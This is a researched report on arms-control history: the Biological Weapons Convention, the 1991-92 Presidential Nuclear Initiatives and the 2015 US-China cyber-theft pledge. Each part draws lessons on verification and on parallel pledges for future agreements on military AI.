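The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans biological weapons completely. It is binding and has no expiry date, but it does not list specific agents, set quantity limits or provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Writers on military AI cite the convention as a warning, although most of its 189 parties seem to have complied.

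### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Preventing disease and protecting people against attack count as peaceful. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The U.S. Department of State publishes the full text with an account of the negotiations.

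The convention defines what it bans by purpose. A state may keep anthrax for peaceful purposes but not as a weapon, and the treaty has no list of forbidden organisms that could go out of date. Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so the parties have never had to amend it to cover genetic engineering, even though scientists were only beginning to splice DNA from different species in 1972. The parties have repeatedly declared at their review conferences, held about every five years, that Article I covers new science. In August 2026 a diplomat chairing talks on the convention drew attention to reports that AI had helped to design viruses unknown in nature. The ban already applies to any such virus that a state makes as a weapon.

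The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar purpose-based rule, plus lists of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. The general rule already banned the Novichok nerve agents as weapons when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the parties did not add them to the lists until 2019.

The drawback is that the same work can be lawful or unlawful depending on the intention behind it.

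| Activity | Lawful purpose | Unlawful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Growing anthrax bacteria in a fermenter | Testing a vaccine | Filling a bomb |
| Drying bacteria into a fine powder | Making a pesticide | Making an agent for people to inhale |
| Breeding a strain that resists antibiotics | Finding drugs that still work | Defeating an enemy's medicines |

An inspector could photograph all of these activities without learning their purpose. In the 1990s Iraq told UN inspectors that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed and pesticide, but the plant had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons, using equipment that could also have made the civilian products.

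The quantity of an agent gives some indication of its purpose, since testing a vaccine doesn't require a tonne of anthrax. But the parties have never agreed on a limit. When they negotiated over inspections in the 1990s, Russia asked for definitions and threshold quantities. Western governments resisted, partly because a threshold might suggest that smaller amounts were always allowed. Bacteria also multiply so quickly that a small stock can soon become a large one.

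Even a country without an offensive programme can face a dispute over Article I. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it worked. American officials considered this defensive research. Critics replied that Article I makes an exception for protective purposes in its clause on agents but not in its clause on weapons. The officials could answer that a bomblet built for a test is not "designed" for hostile purposes. Both readings are defensible, and the convention has no body with the authority to choose between them.

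### Why there were no inspections

In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both biological and chemical weapons until March 1971, when it suddenly accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone, but without inspections. The United States and Britain agreed because they needed Soviet participation. The UN General Assembly commended the text that December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate.

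The United States could accept this because it had already given up the weapons. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and ordered a plan for disposing of American stocks. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* says Nixon's decision helped persuade reluctant states to accept a separate treaty. Because the decision came first, the treaty did not cause American disarmament, though it made a later reversal harder.

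The United States took a different position on chemical weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State, it argued that many governments kept them as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The United States was apparently willing to forgo verification only for weapons it did not much want.

### Complaints and yearly declarations

A state that suspects another of violating the convention can consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may investigate, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. The first formal complaint came only in October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry by three votes to two, with ten abstentions.

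In 1986 the parties added yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure, and expanded them in 1991. Governments report on high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Some treat the declarations as voluntary and others as a political obligation. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the parties submitted one.

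Participation has since improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report by the British observer Richard Guthrie, who covers the convention's meetings, counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the parties. By 12 September 2025, parties had submitted 108 for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The unit has four staff and is the closest thing the convention has to its own organisation.

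The declarations are less useful than the numbers suggest. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, cite doubts about their completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. CBW Events reports broad agreement that they lack the detail needed to judge compliance. They still have a modest benefit, because they can help a government find out what its own laboratories are doing.

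### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union already had military laboratories for biological weapons when it signed the convention. In 1973 and 1974 it added Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug industry. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. Its scientists worked on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. Alibek also said that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to start. Many of the figures depend heavily on Alibek and other defectors, but later visits and Russian admissions confirm that the programme was very large.

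The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the plant and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to visit, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that military work had caused the outbreak. An American-led team then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

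Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments confronted the Soviet leadership privately and did not go to the Security Council. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Soviet officials, including Alibek, visited American sites that December. Alibek had believed that the United States was cheating too, but the visit convinced him that it was not. The lack of inspections had therefore done harm by hiding American compliance from the Soviets as well as the Soviet programme from the Americans.

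In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia began the trilateral process with a joint statement. Russia said it had ended its offensive programme and agreed to let the other two visit nonmilitary biological sites. Reciprocal visits to military sites were to follow. The three countries visited one another's nonmilitary sites in 1993 and 1994, but they could not agree on rules for visiting military ones, and the talks lapsed around 1996. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to the other two. The United States says in its yearly compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

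The trilateral process, which rested on a political statement, secured an admission and access to part of the programme. The binding treaty had secured neither in 17 years. This is some evidence that legal status matters less than people assume. But the process depended on a defector, a collapsing economy and a president willing to discredit the previous regime, none of which negotiators can arrange.

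### The inspection protocol of 2001

The parties had meanwhile begun to look for a general remedy. Government experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations on a binding protocol followed in 1995. In March 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text with four main elements:

- **Declarations:** governments would declare the sites most useful to anyone planning a weapons programme.
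- **Random visits:** inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random.
- **Clarification visits:** a doubtful or missing declaration could lead to a visit.
- **Challenge investigations:** a party could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

*Allergic Reaction*, a mid-2001 article by Rosenberg, an American supporter of the protocol, contains the best case for the text. Rosenberg concedes that inspectors would seldom find proof of a weapon. They would check whether a plant's capabilities made sense for its stated purpose. The article cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who argued that a government that wants to cheat would like to hide its work in a commercial plant, which gives it an excuse to buy equipment. If it must declare the plant and risk a visit, it has to move the work to a secret site, where any sign of activity looks more suspicious.

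The United States had a stricter standard, calling a treaty verifiable only if violations could be detected with high confidence before they became a military threat. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, had told Congress in 2000 that no inspection system could verify the BWC by that standard. He said the aim was greater transparency, which could make cheating harder. The new Bush administration nevertheless objected that the protocol would not catch cheats. It also feared that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets and that the text would weaken export controls.

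Rosenberg's strong reply to the first objection is that the United States had itself weakened the text. American negotiators had insisted on exemptions for defence laboratories, a ban on sampling during ordinary visits, and host-country control over what visitors could see. The purpose of random visits had shrunk from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations". On secrecy, other countries had reported 12 trial visits, concluding each time that visits would be useful and that hosts could protect confidential information. However, most of those countries wanted a protocol, and a friendly trial is easier than a visit to a government with something to hide.

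On 25 July 2001 Mahley announced that the United States would not support the text, even with changes. The talks worked by consensus, so they stopped. The protocol might have failed anyway, because China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan also had serious objections. Rosenberg thought the American position had let them avoid defending those objections. The American argument that a weak inspection system could create false confidence was reasonable, but the United States offered no stronger system, and the parties got no inspections.

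### The working group in 2026

Verification returned to the formal agenda after 21 years when, in 2022, the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes compliance, verification and "possible legally-binding measures". The group, which works by consensus, missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). The parties' annual meeting the following week dealt only with procedure after a dispute in which none of the dozen or so speakers explicitly supported Russia's position (CBW Events, 2025).

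By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of its draft report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Any party can still reject the whole report, so the group is further from success than that figure suggests. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in earlier sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". The group's last five working days run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

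The main recommendation on verification in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) is to create another working group, so even adopting the report would not bring inspections. The new group would consider site visits, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate allegations and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would normally report to the review conference due in 2032, 60 years after the convention opened for signature.

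Delegates argued in August about whether the next group could discuss binding measures. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding", though President Trump had told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. On the last day, the Dutch facilitator settled a related argument over what the experts should cover by following the structure of Article I, which covers prohibited activities, then agents and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. Article I's purpose-based wording was useful because every delegation had already accepted it. According to the United Nations transcript, the facilitator explained that the text deliberately avoids prescribing much.

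The group had less trouble with an accidental ambiguity. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how delegates noticed that earlier conferences had asked for certain reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. No government had anything to gain from reading it as twice a year. The versions in the other official languages all meant every two years, so the delegates agreed on clearer English.

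### Whether the convention failed

For its first 20 years the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. It also failed to stop South Africa, a party since 1975, from running a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, and in between it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. In June 2001 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, testified that 13 countries were seeking biological weapons.

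Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people had feared, and no government is known to have used them on a large scale in war since 1972. CBW Events calls this an underlying success in which the convention played a major part. The convention's role is harder to support than the success itself. Biological weapons are hard to control and may infect the attacker's own people, so many governments would probably have avoided them without a treaty.

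The behaviour of violators is better evidence for a norm. The Soviet Union hid its programme behind a civilian industry and lied about Sverdlovsk for 13 years, which would have been unnecessary if governments thought such weapons acceptable. No state now openly claims a right to have them. When Russia criticised American laboratory work in 2022, it invoked the convention. The ban therefore seems to have become a standard that all states claim to meet and most do. This is worthwhile, but it would not have protected anyone from a Soviet biological attack.

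### The comparison with military AI

Wan and colleagues, who found that many arms control agreements have no oversight, compare military AI with the BWC most directly. A state can develop autonomous weapons on civilian hardware and adapt a model built for logistics or surveillance for targeting. They expect that if arms control for military AI develops as the BWC did, states will sign treaties and submit voluntary reports, but there will be no verification.

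AI closely resembles biotechnology in being dual-use. A drug company's fermenter can grow a weapon, and software that finds lost hikers in drone footage can find soldiers. In both cases, the important evidence is of the owner's intent. Finished AI systems also have a similarly small footprint, since a program that steers a drone toward a target can run on a chip inside the drone. Copying software is easier than growing bacteria and leaves no organism for a laboratory to identify.

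Wan and colleagues also write that the major powers that blocked the 2001 protocol are the ones now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. This description fits the United States, but it fits Russia and China less well. Russia did not openly reject the 2001 protocol, and China objected to it but has been open to a protocol on autonomous weapons.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses nuclear policy as a stand-in for biological and chemical policy, but also describes why comparing AI with nuclear weapons is difficult. Under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can make that distinction for an AI model's behaviour or the purpose of an anthrax culture, so the BWC seems the closer precedent on verification.

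The most important difference between biological weapons and military AI is their military value. The United States gave up biological weapons before the treaty because it saw little use for them, while armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, choose targets and fly drones. A government that broke a ban on AI weapons could expect an advantage in any war, not only in a catastrophe. The convention, which has no inspections, did not stop the Soviet Union from pursuing weapons of doubtful use, and a similar treaty on military AI would be even less likely to prevent violations.

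Military AI also lacks the taboo that surrounds biological weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol outlawed germ warfare decades before the BWC, whose preamble calls it "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Few people feel that way about routine military uses of AI, such as planning supply routes. A taboo might form around a narrower use, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers' public statements suggest that this one has begun to form.

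Training the largest AI models is easier to detect than secret work on biological weapons, because it takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. A secret germ laboratory may look like any other building. But the existence of a data centre, like that of a declared vaccine factory, does not reveal what the people inside are making. Military systems also include many small models that do not need such large sites. Monitoring large data centres might therefore support a limit on the most powerful models, but it would do little to enforce one on targeting software or small drones.

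A purpose-based rule would also need different wording for military AI. The BWC can separate peaceful purposes from hostile ones because it allows no hostile use of biology. Governments do not propose to ban all military uses of AI, so their rule would have to distinguish permitted hostile purposes from banned ones. It could do so clearly by banning systems designed to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, but if it banned AI with "no justification for responsible military purposes", each army would decide which of its weapons had a responsible purpose.

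## The 1991 and 1992 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. Eight days later, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar pledges, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The two countries signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections, yet they probably withdrew more nuclear weapons than have been withdrawn under any treaty.

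### The pledges side by side

In 1991 Bush said the United States would act whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited Gorbachev to "go down this road with us". Each government made promises only about its own weapons, whereas in 1972 the American delegation had tried to define a heavy missile for both countries, and the Soviet side refused.

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
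|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles | Bring home and destroy all | Destroy all and stop making them |
| Nuclear land mines | Already retired | Destroy all and stop making them |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | No pledge | Move to central bases, destroy half |
| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines, and for naval aircraft based on land | Remove all, destroy "many", store the rest in central areas | Remove all, destroy a third, store the rest centrally |
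| Bombs for other aircraft | Keep some | Destroy half |

The fractions in the last column are Yeltsin's. Gorbachev had promised to destroy only "a portion". Neither country published how many weapons it started with, so even an exact fraction did not show how many would be destroyed, and no one defined "central".

Some offers went unmatched. Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests for a year, but the United States kept testing until 1992. It has observed a moratorium since, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Bush proposed that both countries scrap all land-based missiles with several warheads. Gorbachev took 134 of them off daily alert but did not promise to destroy them. He also wanted to negotiate a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. The United States was not ready for such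 talks, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

The withdrawals also differed geographically. The United States removed all its nuclear weapons from South Korea but kept some bombs in Europe. Russia withdrew from Central Europe but kept tactical weapons on its own European territory.

### Why a treaty would have been too slow

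In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. During the coup, US intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces, and American officials were unsure who controlled the nuclear arsenal. Tactical weapons worried them most because they are small and the Soviet army had spread them widely. Bush asked for new proposals in early September and announced the result three weeks later, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*.

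Moscow had the same worry. Sokov and Potter report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. A text in the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev describes plans for a committee to oversee the cuts, with members from Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Gorbachev evidently could no longer assume that the republics would follow orders.

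START I, the treaty on long-range weapons, suggests how long a treaty on tactical weapons might have taken. Negotiations began in 1982, the presidents signed in July 1991, and the treaty took effect in December 1994. The delay after signing was largely due to the Soviet collapse, which left 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). The United States and four successor states had to agree on who would inherit the Soviet Union's obligations. If talks on tactical weapons had begun in October 1991, the Soviet Union would have dissolved less than three months into them. Under the parallel pledges, Russia had withdrawn all tactical weapons from the other republics by the spring of 1992.

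The danger was probably smaller than it looked in Washington. Corin writes that by early 1991 the Soviet military had moved tactical weapons out of every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Sokov and Potter say this withdrawal was still incomplete when Bush spoke. In both accounts, the Soviet military began the withdrawal before Washington asked for it, which helps explain why Gorbachev could respond to Bush so quickly.

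### How much each side could see

Neither government could observe much of what the other did to carry out its pledges. Satellites can photograph missile launchers and storage bunkers, but they cannot count the artillery shells inside a bunker. The pledges did not include any exchange of data. From 1997, the two sides reported their percentage cuts in weapons to each other through a NATO–Russia council, but this ended after the Kosovo war of 1999. Since then, the United States has judged Russia's conduct mainly from its own intelligence.

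Bush could accept this because he risked little. If the Soviet Union had kept its artillery shells, the United States would have lost only weapons that its own generals considered nearly useless. His administration also cared more about where the Soviet warheads were than about the exact total. A warhead hidden in a guarded Russian depot worried it far less than a stolen one, which could have been catastrophic.

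### The results in numbers

The best-known outside estimates come from Joshua Handler, then at Princeton University, whose figures Corin reports. Official figures are few.

| Subject | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| US tactical weapons | 7,165 in 1991, 1,670 in 2001 | Outside estimate (Handler) |
| Soviet, then Russian, tactical weapons | 15,000 to 21,700 in 1991, 3,590 in 2001 | Outside estimate (Handler) |
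| Russia's reduction since 1991 | 75% | Official Russian claim, first made in 2004 |
| US warheads for the Lance missile | 1,170 dismantled by 1997 | Official US documents |
| Russian tactical warheads in 2026 | Up to 2,000 | Official US estimate |
| Russian tactical warheads in 2026 | 1,477 | Outside estimate (Federation of American Scientists) |

The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* gives both 2026 figures. Handler's numbers imply a cut of 77% for the United States and 76% to 83% for Russia.

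The total is much less certain. Corin says the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, which matches Handler's estimates if the Soviet Union started with 15,000. If it started with 21,700, the total is about 23,600. Sokov and Potter put the reduction at 25,000 or more, but they wrote in 2018 and probably included later cuts.

Handler estimated that the United States had 850 Lance warheads to destroy, but official documents showed that it had dismantled 1,170, over a third more than his estimate. The Soviet Union was less open than the United States, so outsiders' estimates of its warheads need a wide margin of error.

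The United States planned to complete its cuts by 1998 but finished in 2003, mainly because it could dismantle only a limited number of warheads a year. Russia missed its deadline of 2000, and Sokov and Potter think it probably finished in 2006 or 2007.

### "Central storage" and the Iskander missile

The two governments meant different things by "central storage". The Americans meant depots far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons, while the Russians meant any depot run by the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defence ministry that guards nuclear warheads. Some of those depots are at naval bases, so a warhead in central storage by the Russian definition could be a short drive from the submarine that used to carry it. In 2007 the directorate's chief, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia could put such weapons back to sea "if necessary". Nobody had asked for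 a definition in 1991, when the urgent task was to get the weapons off the ships.

American officials said publicly in 2004 and 2006 that Russia was falling short of its pledges. Russia's own statements were a poor guide to what it was doing. In April 2004 it told other governments that its cuts were almost complete. Six months later its foreign ministry called the pledges a "goodwill" gesture and said Russia no longer considered itself bound by them, yet Russia apparently kept destroying warheads for two or three more years. In 2018 the ministry said that the pledges, though not legally binding, "remain fully relevant for us today".

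The legal argument that Russia is bound by its pledges was never strong, and neither Russia nor the United States has treated the pledges as more than political. *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (Kartchner and Pitman 2002) does mention that the State Department's legal adviser held in 1976 that parallel unilateral undertakings may amount to an international agreement.

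In 2020 the United States accepted that Russia had gathered its tactical warheads into fewer depots and had probably made the overall cuts it claimed. But it said that Russia still had nuclear warheads for two short-range ground missiles, the SS-21 and its replacement, the Iskander. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to destroy all such warheads, and Verkhovtsev had said in 2007 that Russia had finished doing so. Both his statement and the American one could be true if Russia destroyed its old warheads and later made or adapted others, though Yeltsin had also promised to stop production.

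The missing baseline affects only part of this dispute. Outsiders cannot check Russia's claim of a 75% cut because they do not know how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had. A 75% cut would let Russia keep 3,750 weapons if the Soviet total was 15,000, or 5,425 if it was 21,700. The difference of 1,675 is larger than the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of Russia's whole tactical stockpile today. Verkhovtsev also said that the pledges had required a cut of only 64%, which outsiders cannot check either. In November 1991, the CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* had put the figure at almost 75%.

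Checking a promise to destroy every warhead of one kind does not require knowing how many there were at the start, since a single surviving warhead breaks the promise. Inspectors could therefore, in principle, have settled the argument over the Iskander.

The dispute has faded without a resolution. The State Department's annual compliance report still had a chapter on the initiatives in 2023, but not in 2024 or 2025. The 2025 report covers other political commitments, such as moratoria on nuclear testing, so the pledges' lack of legal force does not explain the omission. In June 2023, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had delivered tactical nuclear warheads to Belarus, undoing part of the 1992 withdrawal.

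### When matched pledges work

Some sceptics think the cuts would have happened anyway. The US Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery. These weapons were expensive and prone to trouble, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have had to dismantle its weapons in any case because of their age.

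This is probably right about the direction of the cuts but not about their timing. Before the coup, the Pentagon's civilian policy staff had strongly opposed the Joint Staff's recommendation, and old weapons can stay in service long after they are needed if nobody orders their removal. Bush's decision also went further than the Joint Staff's study, but not as far as the military was by then willing to go. Sokov and Potter report that the Joint Chiefs had prepared to eliminate all tactical weapons at sea, and that civilian officials insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads in storage. The United States did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

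The sceptics' evidence also helps to explain why the method worked. Armed forces on both sides had little use for many of the weapons, so neither president had to overcome much resistance from generals. Both governments feared a loss of control over Soviet warheads, and each could reduce that danger by acting alone. Bush had good reason to expect a favourable answer because, as the National Security Archive (2016) points out, his steps took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. Small teams could also decide quickly, and the White House kept even the State Department out of the discussion until the last moment.

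Later attempts lacked some of these conditions. They dealt with long-range nuclear weapons, which both countries valued, and no emergency forced either to act. In 2001 President George W. Bush suggested that the United States and Russia each cut these weapons by about two-thirds without a formal agreement. President Vladimir Putin agreed to the cut but wanted a treaty, and the two signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013 President Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the limits in New START by about a third. Russia refused to discuss lower numbers unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

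Parallel statements have a better record of preserving existing limits. When the 1972 Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that they would keep to its terms. Similarly, when New START expired in February 2026, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. But the Kremlin's spokesman called an informal extension "hard to imagine", and a senior State Department official said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement, RFE/RL reported.

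An American president also has less freedom to cut US forces than Bush had in 1991. Kartchner and Pitman describe a 1993 law that bars the president from reducing them "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress.

### A first step for military AI

Proposals to use this method for AI have so far mostly sought declarations rather than changes to weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French declaration that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. The UN resolution of December 2025, which urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control, would produce similar parallel statements. Bush, by contrast, announced that he was removing weapons, and his promise led to physical changes in depots and on ships. A matching declaration on AI might not lead to any change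 that a rival could observe.

Sokov and Potter do not mention AI in their proposals for reviving the method, but one proposal would suit it. They suggest that military aircraft over the Baltic and Black Seas keep their transponders on. The United States could announce that all its uncrewed aircraft and boats in the South China Sea would broadcast their position and a code marking them as uncrewed, and invite China to do the same. A Chinese ship that spotted an American drone on radar could check within seconds whether it was transmitting. Broadcasting would make the drones easier to find and attack, so neither navy would want the pledge to cover wartime or spying missions. The pledge also would not change the weapons or their software.

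Limits on the weapons themselves are harder to find, because rivals mostly cannot see the steps that armed forces would accept most easily. No general is known to want software that can launch nuclear missiles by itself, so armed forces would give up little by promising not to build it, but a rival cannot see whether the software exists. Satellites and patrol ships can detect armed drone boats, and a navy could keep them out of a particular strait for six months as an opening offer. But navies are buying these boats because they expect to need them, whereas the US Army was content to lose its nuclear artillery shells.

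Ageing autonomous weapons may be the closest equivalent to those shells. A government could scrap its older loitering munitions in front of foreign military attachés, publish how many it had owned, and invite its rival to do the same. That figure would provide the baseline that was missing in 1991, though the rival would have to take it on trust. The government would risk little if its rival did not follow, but scrapping old weapons would also be a small concession, and the rival would reasonably ask what the government was buying to replace them.

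## The 2015 US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed that neither government would steal business secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The pledge concerned software, was not legally binding and included no inspections. The two countries now lead the world in AI. Chinese intrusions into foreign companies' networks had fallen sharply by the following summer, but the decline had started more than a year before the pledge. In 2018, the United States accused China of violating the pledge.

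### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, gives the best account of what led to the pledge. In February 2013 Mandiant, which later became part of FireEye, attributed years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. President Barack Obama prepared to raise the subject with Xi that June. Then Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on American cyber operations, which weakened Obama's position.

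The United States then turned to punishment. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial cyber espionage. An April 2015 executive order let the government freeze the property of people who hacked American companies. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, nine days before the pledge, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

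Sanctions would have spoiled the visit, so China had an immediate reason to promise something. The United States gave up very little, because it had always maintained that it did not spy to benefit American companies. Obama also kept the threat of sanctions, telling reporters that he could use them "either retrospectively or prospectively".

### "Knowingly", "competitive advantages" and ordinary spying

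In 2015, the United States and China pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both governments published the same sentence, the White House in *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). They did not do this for their 2026 understanding on military AI.

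The word "knowingly" lets a government say that it did not know what a hacker was doing. According to the transcript in USC US-China Institute's *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015), Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but said that governments should not sponsor theft and should act once they learn of it. On that reading, China would be knowingly supporting a hacker if it did nothing after the United States had identified him. Xi did not adopt this reading, though he promised to take American information seriously.

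The word "knowingly" also leaves open which official has to know. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* said the Chinese state often works through contractors, which makes its role very hard to find. A local security officer might buy stolen files from a contractor without telling anyone in Beijing.

**"Competitive advantages."** Whether a theft breaks the pledge depends on why the thief's government wanted the files. Xi left this condition out when he told reporters, through an interpreter, that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties". He was probably just shortening the sentence, because the Chinese ministry's own list includes the condition twice. One of those two passages, on trade, is not limited to computers, so it would also cover theft by a bribed engineer, but it uses the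 weaker "should not".

The pledge does not restrict spying on governments and armed forces, which both countries wanted to continue. In the months before the pledge, the United States discovered that hackers had stolen background-check files on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. American officials blamed China, but a repeat of that theft would not have broken the pledge.

### A theft from an aircraft maker

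Boeing makes both airliners and military aircraft. In the week of the summit, Chinese companies agreed to buy 300 Boeing aircraft. AVIC, a state-owned group that builds most of China's military aircraft, also signed a document with Boeing on making structures for the 747-8 airliner. A year earlier, US prosecutors had charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on Boeing's C-17 military transport. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016.

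If hackers had copied the design files for the C-17's wing after the pledge, whether the theft violated the pledge would have depended on events that Boeing could not see.

| What happens to the files | Why it is ordinary espionage | Why it is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese air force studies the C-17's weaknesses | The purpose is purely military | No good argument |
| A state-owned manufacturer copies the wing for a military transport | The armed forces wanted the aircraft | The manufacturer is a company, and may export the aircraft in competition with Boeing |
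| The manufacturer later uses the same methods in an airliner | The intent at the time of the theft was military | A company gained a commercial advantage over Boeing |
| A contractor steals the files unasked and sells them to the manufacturer | The government did not know | Officials tolerated the contractor and a state-owned company paid |

In the third case, both governments could be sincere, because China would be describing the intent of the theft and the United States its result. The pledge's wording favours China because it refers to intent, but the United States could reply that a government which gives military secrets to a group that also makes airliners must expect the group to use them commercially.

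Boeing's investigators would know only which files had left the network. FireEye calls such cases a "gray area" and cites navigation technology, which has military and commercial uses. It concludes that outsiders cannot definitively classify a theft without seeing how the thief uses the data.

The ambiguity also protects the United States. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had penetrated the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American officials said the purpose was national security, and China had no way to check whether anything useful had reached Huawei's American competitors.

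### The ministerial dialogue and the hotline

The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to report on the results. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of the responses, and a hotline would handle problems with requests. All of this was subject to national law, which gave either side an easy excuse to refuse.

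According to the EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, the most measurable commitment was for the dialogue to meet before the end of 2015. It met that December and twice in 2016. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that China sent senior officials to the second round, in June 2016, even though the US secretary of homeland security had pulled out after the mass shooting in Orlando.

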